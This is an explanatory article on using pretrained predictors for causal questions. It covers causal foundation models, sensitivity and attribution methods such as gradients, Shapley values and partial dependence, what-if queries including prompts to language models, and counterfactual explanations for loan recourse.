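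A pretrained network can also serve only as a predictor, with a conventional estimator handling the causal step. *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) reports an error of 0.14 for TabPFN combined with such an estimator in the back-door setting, compared with 0.21 for CausalPFN, 0.23 for CausalFM and 0.36 for Do-PFN. In the front-door setting, a neural network combined with the front-door formula had an error of 0.23, while Do-PFN had 0.37 and CausalFM 0.55.

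The choice of estimator still matters. Mourao and colleagues found that TabPFN was badly biased when used to predict outcomes for back-door adjustment, but worked well when they used it to predict who was treated and weighted the patients accordingly. *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?* (2026) tested TabPFN and a similar network, Mitra, in estimators that, like double machine learning, predict both treatment and outcome. Only these two networks consistently approached the correct coverage as the datasets grew, although coverage could be poor with 200 cases without cross-fitting.

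On this evidence, an analyst who has an adjustment set should prefer to use a pretrained predictor inside a conventional estimator. This approach does at least as well in most of these tests and keeps the causal assumptions visible.

### Partial graphs and joint prediction

Users often know something about the graph that a broad prior leaves out. *Use What You Know* lets them enter it in a table with one entry for each ordered pair of variables: 1 if the first causes the second, directly or indirectly, −1 if it does not, and 0 if they don't know. The order of events alone settles many entries, since later variables can't cause earlier ones. The training tables have varying amounts of missing information, so one network can handle any amount of knowledge. Leaving an entry unknown did much less harm than getting it wrong.

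Partial knowledge of the causal graph helped on three of four benchmark datasets. On one of them, it reduced the relative error in the average effect from 0.46 to 0.17. A purely predictive network trained on the same prior had an error of 0.38, lower than that of the causal network without graph information. The benchmark has no hidden confounding, so an ordinary prediction with the treatment changed is correct, but the causal network also gave weight to graphs in which that prediction would be wrong. The method does not allow for hidden variables.

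*A Causal Foundation Model for Structure and Outcome Prediction* (Zhu, Mansoldo and colleagues, 2026) trains one network to predict the causal graph as well as passive, interventional and counterfactual outcomes. The network also estimates which pairs of variables share a hidden cause, and the user can supply a graph. On simulated systems with a type of equation absent from its training, its mean squared error for interventions was 0.77, compared with 0.89 for the best conventional method and 0.97 for Do-PFN. Supplying the true graph lowered the error to 0.74 but did not improve passive predictions.

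The predicted graphs were also much better than those of classic algorithms. Given one pair of variables with an arrow and one without, the network scored the real arrow higher 89 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the PC algorithm. For hidden common causes, the rates were 83 percent for the network and 56 percent for FCI. But only the equations were new in this test. Given records of X and Y from the running example, the network could at best estimate how often its simulator produces a hidden cause when the data look like that.

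For counterfactuals, even a complete graph leaves the prior something to decide. In the earlier example with the flipped noise, where the counterfactual outcome could be 3 or 1, a network trained mostly on additive noise will favor 3. Danisman, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks*, address the related question of how much an effect varies between similar cases. If the outcomes with and without treatment have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₀ and correlation ρ, the variance of the individual effect is

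σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀.

If the two possible outcomes each have a standard deviation of 10, the effect is the same for every case when the correlation between them, ρ, is 1, and has a standard deviation of about 14 when ρ is 0. Nobody observes both outcomes of the same case, so real data don't determine ρ. Earlier models mostly treated the two outcomes as independent. Danisman and colleagues instead train on both simulated outcomes of each case, which improved accuracy in most of their tests. Their approach is probably more realistic than assuming independence, but ρ still depends on the simulator.

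### Looking for causal information inside TabPFN

TabPFN might have learned to represent causal graphs without being trained to predict them, since its training data come from structural causal models. *Does TabPFN Understand Causal Structures?* (2025) tested this by freezing TabPFN and training a second network, a decoder, to predict the causal graph from TabPFN's internal activations, using simulated datasets with known graphs. The decoder distinguished real arrows from absent ones nearly as well as a network built for causal discovery. It did best with activations from the middle layers, and it did worse when TabPFN's weights were random instead of trained.

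These results show that TabPFN's training makes causal structure easier to extract, but not that TabPFN uses this structure when it makes predictions. The design of the decoder mattered about as much as the choice of activations, so some of the causal inference may take place in the decoder. Half the data in the test datasets also came from interventions, which the researchers labeled in the input, so the decoder's success is weak evidence of what TabPFN could extract from purely observational data.

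### Noticing that data fall outside the prior

Causal PFNs still depend on unverifiable assumptions, which are encoded in the prior, though Danisman and colleagues write that encoding them there resolves the problem. An analyst who uses an adjustment set has to name the variables in it, and a colleague can object that one is missing. With a causal foundation model, the corresponding assumption may be a line in the simulator's code. Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Data-informed Adaptation of Foundation Models for Causal Effect Estimation*, argue that pretraining makes it harder to see which assumptions apply to a given dataset. Stith and colleagues know of no published research on the quality of causal priors.

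Users can still detect some mismatches. For example, they can hold back some of the records, have the model predict each case's outcome under the treatment it actually received, and compare the predictions with the recorded outcomes. If the features account for all confounding, the predictions should be right on average for every kind of case. Large errors suggest that the data have a form the prior rarely generates.

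A more informative check uses Mourao and colleagues' procedure. The user estimates from her own records how treatment depends on the features and how the outcome depends on the treatment and features, then simulates new datasets from these estimates. Because she knows the effect in the simulation, she can see whether the model recovers it and how often its intervals contain it. This would have revealed CausalPFN's bias in the pancreatitis example. A quicker check is to compare the model's estimate with one from a conventional method that uses the same features. A large disagreement is a reason to distrust at least one of the estimates.

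Ma and Wolfinger propose an automatic check that uses TabPFN to represent each case in several ways, for example by what predicts its treatment or its outcome, and tests whether cases close together in a representation have similar outcomes. Their method then estimates the effect with the representation that does best on this test. The method had the best average rank on three standard benchmarks, but they state that it still relies on the standard identifying assumptions.

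None of these checks can detect a hidden confounder that leaves no trace in the records. If the original model from the running example had produced the data, a network trained on simulations without hidden confounders would pass every check and still return an effect of 2. Ma, Frauen and colleagues therefore advise CausalFM users to choose the causal setting using subject knowledge, and to run a confounding sensitivity analysis if they doubt its assumptions.

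## Measuring how a prediction responds to each input

Someone with a trained predictor that forecasts well, but no causal graph or adjustment set, can still apply input sensitivity analysis. The results describe how the network behaves, and can be read as describing the world only if further conditions hold.

### Gradients and finite perturbations

The gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ is the slope of the predictor f with respect to the input xᵢ, for one case and with all other inputs unchanged. Backpropagation, the procedure that works out how to adjust a network's weights during training, can also compute the gradients for all inputs in a single backward pass, so the method is practical even for a weather map with millions of values. If the network has many outputs, the analyst first has to pick a single number to differentiate, such as the average temperature of a region.

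Developers usually rescale the inputs before training, so an analyst who measures the slope of the prediction with respect to each input has to convert the slopes back to the original units. If she averages the slopes over many cases, positive and negative values can cancel. Averaging their absolute values avoids this but discards the direction of the response.

A gradient describes only very small changes. If f(x) = x², the gradient at 0 is 0, although moving the input to 1 raises the output by 1. A finite perturbation measures such a change directly:

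[f(xᵢ + h, other inputs) − f(xᵢ, other inputs)] / h.

The analyst has to choose h, the size of the change to the input. A very small change approximates the gradient, and a large one may move the input outside the range of the data.

Both methods change one input alone, which is a problem when inputs are correlated. Suppose inputs A and B are equal in every record and the outcome is 2A on average. The predictors 2A, 2B and A + B then give the same output for every record, but their gradients with respect to A are 2, 0 and 1. Which predictor training produces depends on details such as the random initial weights. If A and B are only nearly equal, one predictor fits the records better than the others, but only slightly.

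### Variance shares

Sobol indices measure how much of the variation in a predictor's output comes from each input. There are two common versions:

first-order index = Var(E[f | Xᵢ]) / Var(f),
total index = E[Var(f | all inputs except Xᵢ)] / Var(f).

The first-order index is the share of the variance that disappears, on average, once Xᵢ is known. The total index is the share that remains, on average, when every input except Xᵢ is known. If the inputs are independent, the first-order indices add up to at most 1, and any remainder comes from interactions between inputs.

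With correlated inputs the shares no longer add up in this way. In the running example, a predictor trained on both X and Z learns x + 2z. Its indices depend heavily on how the analyst draws the inputs:

| | Share of X | Share of Z |
|---|---|---|
| X and Z drawn independently, either index | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| X and Z drawn together, first-order index | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| X and Z drawn together, total index | 0.1 | 0.2 |

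The first-order indices in the second row are large because knowing X also reveals a good deal about Z, and vice versa. The total indices are small because little uncertainty about X remains once Z is known.

Even with independent inputs, a variance share is not an effect, because it has no sign and depends on how much the input varies. If a hotel rarely changed its prices, price would have a share close to zero even if guests reacted strongly to them.

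### Partial dependence plots

A partial dependence plot shows the average output as one input varies. The analyst sets X to x in every record, leaves the record's other inputs S as they are, and averages the outputs:

PD(x) = (1/n) Σ f(x, sₖ), summed over the n records.

For the predictor x + 2z, this gives x plus a constant close to 0, so the slope is 1. Averaging only over records that actually have X = x would give 2x.

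An average can hide opposite responses. If f = x · z and Z averages 0, the partial dependence plot for X is flat, although the output rises with x when z is positive and falls when z is negative. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot shows both responses by drawing a separate curve for each record.

If X and S are strongly correlated, many combinations (x, sₖ) never occur in reality, so the average includes extrapolated outputs, like the prediction for a low price on New Year's Eve.

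### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among the players who earned it together. Here they divide the difference between one case's prediction and the average prediction among the inputs. Let v(T) be the expected output when only the inputs in the set T are known. With n inputs, the value for input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(T with i) − v(T) ],

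where the sum runs over all sets T that do not contain i. In other words, one reveals the inputs one at a time in random order, and φᵢ is the average change in the expected output when input i is revealed. The number of sets doubles with each additional input, so software such as the popular package SHAP usually relies on approximations.

The formula does not specify how to average over the unknown inputs. The marginal version draws them from their overall distribution, while the conditional version draws them from cases that share the known values. As Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the two agree in general only if the inputs are independent. For the predictor x + 2z and a case with X = 1 and Z = 0, the marginal version attributes 1 to X and 0 to Z, while the conditional version attributes 1.5 to X and −0.5 to Z.

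Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for the marginal version. They consider the predictor f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which ignores its second input, on data where the two inputs are always equal and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. When both inputs are 1, the prediction is 1/2 above its average. The conditional version attributes half of this difference to each input, although the second has no effect on the prediction, while the marginal version attributes all of it to the first.

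Janzing and colleagues justify this method causally, by distinguishing the real features of an object from the numbers entered into the program. Entering a different number for one input leaves the other inputs as they were, so drawing those from their overall distribution correctly describes an intervention on the program. This argument concerns only what causes the program's output, and they state explicitly that it does not concern causal relations among the features outside the computer.

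Shapley values also differ from gradients because they measure a contribution relative to a reference. The predictor 2x has a slope of 2 everywhere, but if the average of X is 0, a case with X = 0 gets a Shapley value of 0. The choice of reference also affects the results of related methods. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that calculates the global average temperature from a temperature map. When its developers explained the result for 2022, land and midlatitude oceans stood out relative to the years 1850–1880, while the tropics and subtropics stood out relative to a temperature of zero everywhere.

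### The most accurate predictor can have the wrong slope

Whichever method the analyst uses, the answer depends on which inputs the predictor has. In the running example, where the true effect of X is 1, adding Z corrects the slope, and adding W = Y + noise, the effect of the outcome introduced earlier, makes it wrong again:

| Inputs | Best predictor | Error variance | Sensitivity to X |
|---|---|---|---|
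| X | 2x | 3 | 2 |
| X and Z | x + 2z | 1 | 1 |
| X, Z and W | (x + 2z + w)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

W halves the slope because X and Z predict Y with an error of variance 1, and W measures Y with an error of the same variance. The best estimate of Y is therefore the average of W and the prediction from X and Z, in which x has a weight of 1/2.

The sensitivity of 0.5 comes from raising X while keeping W unchanged. In reality, raising X by one unit would raise Y by one unit, which would also raise W by one unit. Entering both changes would raise the prediction by 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, the true effect. But the analyst would have to know how much W responds to X, which in this example is the effect she is looking for.

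The sensitivity to X becomes more misleading as W measures the outcome more accurately. If the noise in W has variance v, the error variance and the sensitivity to X are both v/(1 + v), or about 0.09 at v = 0.1. Someone who keeps improving such a predictor will see the apparent effect of X shrink toward zero.

Medical records contain many columns like W. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained two models to predict coronary artery disease from 11 features. Chest pain and the slope of an electrocardiogram segment were among the most important features in both models. These are largely signs of the disease, which makes them useful for diagnosis, but relieving someone's chest pain would not unblock an artery. Padmanabhan and colleagues therefore warn that their explanations describe associations the models have learned.

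### When a sensitivity is a causal effect

A partial dependence plot can show a causal effect. Zhao and Hastie (2019) point out in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* that its formula is the same as the back-door adjustment formula with all the other inputs as the adjustment set. The curve therefore shows the average outcome under do(X = x) if the other inputs satisfy the back-door criterion, there is overlap for every value of X on the plot, and the predictor is close to the true conditional expectation.

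Under the same conditions, the gradient for a case is the effect of a small change in X among cases with the same other inputs. But the predictor's slope must also be accurate, which is a stronger requirement.

In the table above, only the predictor trained on X and Z meets these conditions. W violates the back-door criterion because it is an indirect effect of X. The analyst can't tell from the network which inputs are effects of X, so they need to know something about the causal graph.

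Zhao and Hastie try this on the prices of homes in 506 areas around Boston. They assume that air pollution doesn't cause any of the other recorded variables, such as crime or the age of the houses, and that these variables account for all confounding. Under these assumptions, the plots suggest that pollution has little effect on prices until it reaches a fairly high level, and then prices drop. Zhao and Hastie don't settle whether pollution causes the drop or remaining confounding explains it.

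They also use data on 398 car models. The time a car takes to cover 400 meters is strongly correlated with its fuel economy, but the partial dependence plots suggest only a small effect. The shape of the curve also differs between three learning algorithms trained on the same data. Differences between algorithms can easily exceed an effect this small.

A car's country of origin is an example of an input X that affects other inputs. Japanese cars in these data travel much farther on a gallon than American ones, but American engines are also more than twice as large on average. When engine size and the other characteristics are held fixed, the Japanese cars have only a slight advantage. This smaller difference can be a valid estimate of a different quantity, the part of origin's effect that does not go through the other inputs. *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation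 of Partial Regression* (2025) derives the conditions under which this interpretation holds in linear models. Even in those models it can fail, for instance if a hidden cause affects both engine size and fuel economy.

Other researchers have tried to build the causal relations among the inputs into Shapley values. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) computes v(T) from what would happen if someone set the inputs in T from outside. For the predictor x + 2z with X = 1 and Z = 1, the marginal version attributes 1 to X and 2 to Z, while the causal version attributes 0.5 to X and 2.5 to Z because Z also gets credit for raising X.

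This requires a graph. *Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) learns one with the PC algorithm, estimates the strength of each causal link from the data and reweights the attributions accordingly. Its causal information therefore comes entirely from the discovery step, which has the weaknesses discussed earlier. If X is the predictor's only input, all these versions attribute 2x to X because no other input can share the credit.

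### What probing reveals about the network

Sensitivity analysis can uncover problems in a model before anyone relies on it, even when the results are not reliable evidence about the world. Zhao and Hastie recount a well-known case in which a model for patients with pneumonia learned that those with asthma were less likely to die. The hospital sent these patients straight to intensive care, where they got better treatment. The model had correctly learned a pattern in the records, but using the model to decide whom to admit could have been deadly. Padmanabhan and colleagues cite a similar problem in a network for detecting pneumonia, which relied on marks specific to each hospital's X-rays.

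Summaries of a network's behavior can mislead, though. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six explanation methods on four tasks, where the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Much of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) warn that for complex models, Shapley values can change so much between similar cases that they reveal little about the model's behavior. They recommend reporting this variation along with the values.

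Researchers can also intervene inside the network. In *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, Gu and Last (2026) did this with GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather forecasting network. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a layer's activations into many features, few of which are active at once. They labeled some features by the weather in which those features tend to be active, then changed the features' strength at every step of a forecast.

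In GraphCast's forecasts of seven tropical cyclones that intensified rapidly, reducing a feature associated with convection to its usual level in calm weather removed a median of 2.5 hectopascals from the predicted fall in central pressure. Doing the same to a feature associated with low-level rotation removed 3.0 hectopascals, while changing other features that are active about as often removed less than 0.1. These controlled interventions show that GraphCast's cyclone forecasts depend on the two features.

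They don't show that the features represent convection and rotation, as Gu and Last acknowledge. Some features that matter have no evident physical meaning. One of them is active at the same points of GraphCast's computational grid whatever the weather, but removing it raised the error in a standard measure of global pressure patterns by 19 percent.

The results on improving forecasts need more caution. GraphCast tends to underestimate how much cyclones intensify, and amplifying the convection feature reduced the pressure error by a median of 51 percent when the best strength for each storm was chosen in hindsight. When Gu and Last instead used the other six storms to choose the strength for each storm, the median error was 7.4 hectopascals, worse than the unmodified forecast's 6.4. The rotation feature still helped, with an error of 2.5, but adding the average error of the other storms to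 the forecast did slightly better, at 2.3.

### Accurate forecasts with inaccurate gradients

Sensitivities can be wrong even when the inputs include everything that matters, because low prediction error doesn't guarantee accurate slopes. Suppose the true relation is Y = x and a network has learned x + 0.1 · sin(50x). Its mean squared error is only about 0.005, but its slope is 1 + 5 · cos(50x), which swings between −4 and 6.

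Higgs and colleagues found a milder version of this in the Lorenz system, three equations that describe a very simplified form of convection. Their network predicted the state a short time ahead, explaining 99.99 percent of the variance. But its gradients were often further from those of the equations in the stable regions, where its forecasts were more accurate, than in the unstable region, where small differences grow quickly. This is probably because errors hardly grow in the stable regions, so a network can have the wrong gradients there and still forecast well.

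The evidence for real weather models is mixed. Higgs and colleagues describe a study of the storm Xynthia in which a network and a physical model had similar sensitivities. In another comparison, GraphCast overestimated the influence of moisture about tenfold. But a network and a physical model may differ in resolution, variables and much else, so it is hard to tell what causes a mismatch.

In *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training networks on a simulation whose gradients they could compute. The simulation models a two-dimensional layer of fluid, warm at the bottom and cold at the top, in which plumes rise and sink. They trained four networks of different designs on the same 50 simulated runs, with the same loss function and optimizer, and tested them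 on 20 new runs. Each network predicts the temperature and velocity fields one step ahead, then uses its own prediction as the next input.

All four networks forecast well, with an average error that stayed below about 12 percent of the size of the fields over 100 steps. Chen and colleagues then computed how the average temperature of a small target region at step 20 depends on the temperature and velocity everywhere at earlier times. They took the true values from an adjoint model, which computes the gradients of the simulation itself. These values are causal effects of small changes to the fluid, and there are no hidden confounders because the networks receive the complete state.

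They measured agreement by relative error and cosine similarity. The relative error is the size of the difference between the two sensitivity fields divided by the size of the true one. The cosine similarity compares only the fields' patterns, and is 1 if they match exactly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

| Network | Rank by forecast accuracy | Mean relative error of sensitivities | Mean similarity to true sensitivities |
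|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | about 0.6 | about 0.8 |
| Swin Transformer | 2 | close to 2 | about 0.3 |
| AFNO | 3 | about 1.4 | about 0.5 |
| FNO | 4 | close to 2 | about 0.3 |

Three of the four networks typically had a relative error above 1, the error that comes from assuming no input has any influence. The Swin Transformer forecast almost as accurately as the best network over the first 20 steps, but its sensitivities were no more accurate than those of the worst forecaster. The true temperature sensitivity forms a continuous band along the path by which fluid reaches the target region. The Swin Transformer's map breaks this band into patches of positive and negative values, which are exaggerated near the target.

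Other target regions and longer forecasts gave similar results. Chen and colleagues also changed the initial state by finite amounts and reran the simulation and the networks. Each network responded much as its gradients predicted, so the gradients described the networks correctly, but the networks had learned the wrong responses. Chen and colleagues point out that training on forecast error constrains a network's gradients only indirectly.

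The experiment doesn't settle which design is best. Its confidence intervals reflect differences between the 20 test runs, but not between networks trained from different random starting weights. Chen and colleagues offer hypotheses about why some designs might learn better gradients. The experiment does show that even with complete inputs and no confounding, a good forecast is weak evidence that the model's sensitivities are correct.

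### El Niño forecasts without a reference

Most users have no adjoint model to compare with. Chen and colleagues addressed this case with CTEFNet, a network that forecasts El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. It uses 12 months of maps of nine variables, including sea surface temperature and wind, to predict the temperature of a region of the central Pacific for the next 24 months. They computed how sensitive its forecasts were to the input maps for 11 El Niño events between 1980 and 2021, and assessed the results in three ways.

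They left out each event in turn to check whether the sensitivities were consistent across events, and the main patterns remained. They also changed temperatures and winds by realistic amounts in three ocean regions, and the forecasts responded about as the gradients predicted. Finally, they compared the patterns with established explanations of El Niño. For example, the forecasts respond to warmth in the eastern Pacific and to westerly winds, which fits a known feedback in which warming weakens the trade winds and weaker winds cause more warming.

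The first two checks test only the network. In the convection experiment, all four networks responded to finite changes as their gradients predicted, including those with badly wrong sensitivities, so passing this check is weak evidence about how the Pacific behaves. Consistency across events is also limited evidence, because the same trained network produced all 11 maps.

Agreement with known mechanisms is more informative, because a network with fragmented gradients like those of the Swin Transformer would probably not show such coherent patterns. But it can't show whether an input causes El Niño or is only correlated with it. For example, the forecasts also rise when the tropical North Atlantic is cooler. Climate scientists have proposed a mechanism by which Atlantic cooling promotes El Niño, but a network could learn the same response if something else caused both. Chen and colleagues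 describe the agreement as consistency with established dynamics rather than direct validation. They still consider it enough to support using such maps to monitor early signs of El Niño and decide where to take measurements, and an association may be enough for those purposes.

### Checks worth running

The easiest way to check whether the data determine a network's sensitivities is to retrain it with other random seeds. If two inputs are nearly identical, the slope for each may change a lot between runs while the error stays the same. The sum of the two slopes is usually more stable, so it makes sense to vary such inputs together. Training other kinds of models on the same inputs is a further test, as the car data showed. Adding an input of random numbers shows how large a sensitivity can arise by chance.

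A slope can be stable across seeds without being causal. Well-trained networks with X as their only input will all have a slope close to 2, whether they were trained on records from the running example or its twin.

Changing the set of inputs shows how much a slope depends on which other variables are included, which new seeds can't show. In the running example, the slope for X ranged from 2 to 0.5 across the three sets of inputs, and it is also 0.5 with X and W but not Z. These slopes can't all be the causal effect, but an analyst shouldn't pick the most common value or the one with the lowest error, since both would lead her to 0.5. She has to decide which inputs belong in the adjustment set, and the order of events is a good place to start. Anything recorded before X was set can't be an effect of X, and anything recorded after the outcome, like W, should usually be left out.

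It also helps to compare gradients with finite perturbations of several sizes, and to mark on each plot where the records lie. If the response to a step of realistic size differs greatly from what the gradient implies, the gradient is a poor guide to any change someone might make. A curve that bends sharply just where the data end probably reflects the network's extrapolation.

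## Posing a what-if query and reading the answer

Gradients and partial dependence plots describe a predictor's responses in general, but a manager usually has a narrower question, such as how many more rooms the hotel would fill next Saturday at 120 euros than at 150. A what-if query answers such a question in four steps:

1. State the intervention: what changes, from which value to which, for which cases, and how somebody would bring it about.
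2. Decide what happens to every other input. Inputs that the change can't affect keep their recorded values, and inputs that it would affect must take the values they would then have.
3. Run the predictor on the original inputs and on the altered ones.
4. Subtract the first output from the second, and read the difference as the effect.

Both outputs being compared should come from the predictor. In the running example, suppose a case has X = 1, Z = 1 and Y = 4, and the predictor has learned x + 2z. It returns 3 for the recorded inputs and 2 with X set to 0, so the query correctly gives an effect of −1. Subtracting the recorded outcome from the second output would give −2, because the recorded outcome also includes this case's noise.

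The procedure does not correct for confounding, so the same query would give twice the true effect if Z were not among the inputs. A query can mislead even when the inputs account for all confounding.

### Inputs downstream of the change

Suppose that

M = 0.5X + noise,
Y = X + 2M + noise,

with independent noises and no hidden causes. X could be a hotel's advertising, M the inquiries it gets and Y its bookings. A predictor trained on X and M learns x + 2m. If an analyst raises X by one unit and leaves M as recorded, the output rises by 1. In reality, raising X would also raise M by 0.5, which adds another 1 to Y, so the full effect is 2.

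The answer of 1 is correct for a different intervention, in which somebody raises X and also holds M fixed. Few people who ask about advertising have that in mind. Zapata Gonzalez gives the example of a factory that wants to know how much energy it would use if every batch had 300 units. An ordinary what-if query changes the batch size but keeps the recorded number of workers, even though that number depends on the batch size.

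One remedy is to retrain the predictor without M. It then learns 2x, which gives the full effect because nothing confounds X and Y here. The other is to change M along with X, which requires an estimate of how M depends on X. *A Visual Analytics Approach for Exploratory Causal Analysis* (Xie, Du and Wu, 2020) presents a tool for marketers that takes this second approach. It learns a causal graph from their data and shows how changing one variable would affect the others, including side effects. If the learned graph is wrong, the predicted effects may be wrong too.

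The analyst also has to set M the same way in both runs. Take a case with X = 1 and M = 1.5, for which the predictor returns 4. Raising X to 2 would raise this case's M to 2 and the output to 6, an increase of 2. If she instead fills in the average M for cases with X = 2, which is 1, the output stays at 4 and advertising seems to have no effect. Using the average M for each value of X in both runs gives outputs of 2 and 4, which again differ by 2.

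### Altered cases unlike any in the records

In the running example, suppose somebody asks what would happen at X = 5 in a case with Z = −2. This combination is much rarer than either value alone. About 2 percent of cases have a Z below −2, and about 2 in 10,000 have an X above 5. X is Z plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, so the expected X for this case is −2, and 5 is seven standard deviations higher. Only about one in 800 billion cases with Z = −2 would have an X that high.

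The true average outcome under this intervention is 5 + 2 · (−2) = 1, and a network that has learned x + 2z everywhere will return it. Suppose a second network returns the same outputs, except that it adds 10 for every unit by which x exceeds z + 5. It would return 21 for this query, but its mean squared error on held-out records would be higher by only about two millionths, which is too small a difference for any ordinary test set to show which network to trust.

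The analyst can catch this with the overlap check described earlier, which predicts X from the other inputs. She can also run the query on several networks trained with different seeds. If their predictions differ for the altered case but not for the recorded one, the answer depends on extrapolation. Matching predictions may still share the same error. It is often best to ask about a smaller change, for which similar cases exist.

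### Prompts that change more than intended

Researchers and firms also pose what-if queries to large language models. They describe a customer or survey respondent in a prompt, change one detail, such as a price, and compare the answers. The prompt doesn't specify most things about the person and the situation, and changing the one detail can also change the model's assumptions about them.

Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, show this with 40 grocery products, each at 11 prices from zero to twice the regular price. They asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to fill in other details of the shopping trip. When the current price was higher, the model also gave higher prices for the customer's last purchase and for a competing product, and a longer time until the product expired. In a real shop, randomizing today's price could not change what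 a customer paid last time.

The resulting demand curve was implausible because the simulated customers became more likely to buy as the price rose from low levels, and less likely only at higher prices. This pattern remained when Gui and Toubia left out the price of zero, which is probably rare in the model's training data. In their survey of about 1,000 people in the United States, demand fell as the price rose.

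Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, trace the problem to the difference between association and intervention. Let L be the details in the prompt, A the edited detail and U everything left open. The model's average answer is then

Σ E[Y | A = a, U = u, L] · P(U = u | A = a, L),

summed over all u. A randomized experiment would weight each u by P(U = u | L), which doesn't depend on a. This is the same difference as between an ordinary conditional expectation and the adjustment formula. For example, if a simulated user talks to a health coach who uses technical language, the model may continue the conversation as a serious athlete would. A comparison with a plainer coach then compares two different kinds of user.

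To detect such shifts, Lin and colleagues ask the simulated users control questions about things the intervention shouldn't change, such as their race or citizenship. In one experiment, the users read a leading statement before a political survey question. In two others, they discussed a book or a film with an assistant that either praised or criticized it. The answers to the control questions differed between conditions for most of the six models, though for two of the smaller models they differed very little in the film experiment.

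Some of the difference is due to chance, since the measure is above zero in any finite sample. Some control questions were also imperfect. For example, a leading statement might change how real people describe their politics. But adding more details about each user to the prompt also changed the estimated effects, which shouldn't happen if the users in both conditions were already alike.

Adding details works like conditioning on an adjustment set, and the choice of details matters. Specifying region, income, education and marital status sometimes made the shift larger. Adding answers to questions tailored to the experiment usually made it smaller, although one model hardly improved in the conversations. Gui and Toubia found that demographic details only partly helped, and that mentioning a competitor's price gives it more weight than it has for ordinary shoppers. They recommend telling the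 model how the experiment works, which improved the results for every model they tested.

Instructions can also limit the problem without removing it. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) examines whether a preference stated in a prompt affects unrelated choices. An instruction about the preference's scope reduced this spillover in all eight models tested, but kept it consistently low over ten-turn conversations in only three.

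Edited prompts can mislead even someone who only wants to know how the model behaves, because any edit changes the wording as well as the fact in question. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9 percent of them. Rewording one sentence instead changed 14.1 percent of the answers, a statistically indistinguishable share, so the first result does not by itself show gender bias. They recommend comparing an edit's effect with that of a paraphrase that changes about as many words. When they applied this comparison to an earlier study of medical prompts, only 5 of 120 tests found a significant effect. The method did detect bias in a test where models inferred people's occupations from short biographies.

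### Counterfactual explanations and loan advice

A rejected loan applicant may receive a "counterfactual explanation", such as "you would have been approved with $5,000 more in the bank". It reports the smallest change to the inputs that would have changed the predictor's decision. Shmueli, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *From What Ifs to Insights*, point out that this reverses the usual causal question, which starts with a change and asks what the outcome would be. Here the search starts with the desired output and looks for inputs that produce it. The search needs only the predictor, so its result may be a poor guide to what will happen if the applicant acts on it.

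Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give an example in which a bank approves a loan if salary plus five times the bank balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 scores $200,000. The explanation would be that he needs a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if people in his position save 30 percent of their salary, a raise of $10,000 would also add $3,000 to his balance, which is enough for approval. The $25,000 raise in the explanation is two and a half times as large as necessary because it assumes that his balance stays the same when his salary rises.

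The applicant could also follow the advice in ways that help him less:

| What he does | Salary | Balance | Score | Decision | Ability to repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gets a raise and saves 30 percent of it | $85,000 | $28,000 | $225,000 | Approved | Better |
| Borrows $5,000 from a relative until the bank decides | $75,000 | $30,000 | $225,000 | Approved | No better |
| Takes a job in an expensive city and spends $5,000 on the move | $100,000 | $20,000 | $200,000 | Refused | No better if rent takes up the raise |

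Borrowing from a relative changes the decision without changing his ability to repay, and moving to the city may change neither. Karimi and colleagues proved that changing only the inputs named in an explanation is generally guaranteed to work only if those inputs don't affect any others. They propose searching instead for the intervention that takes the least effort, using a structural causal model to predict how the other inputs would change. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites a later proof by Karimi and others that guaranteeing an intervention will work requires the full causal model, although a causal graph is enough to find one that will probably work.

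Their method solves the problem of frozen inputs, but it still looks for changes that would alter the predictor's decision, so it could recommend borrowing from the relative. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2021) describes a similar problem in car insurance. Defensive drivers tend to own minivans, so a predictor may assign minivan owners a lower premium, but buying a minivan doesn't make anyone a safer driver. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) therefore requires that the advice improve the outcome itself, which restricts it to changing causes of the outcome.

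Advice that only changes the decision may also stop working once many people follow it. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, imagine a company that screens applicants for programming jobs. Its predictor might favor applicants who have a master's degree in software engineering or are active on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Applicants learn something by earning the degree, but they can use software to generate GitHub activity. If many rejected applicants do this, GitHub activity will no longer indicate skill, and the next version of the predictor will give it no weight. In the paper's experiments, both counterfactual explanations and the method of Karimi and colleagues often gave advice that retraining made invalid. Advice that targeted the outcome remained valid in a wide range of simulated settings.

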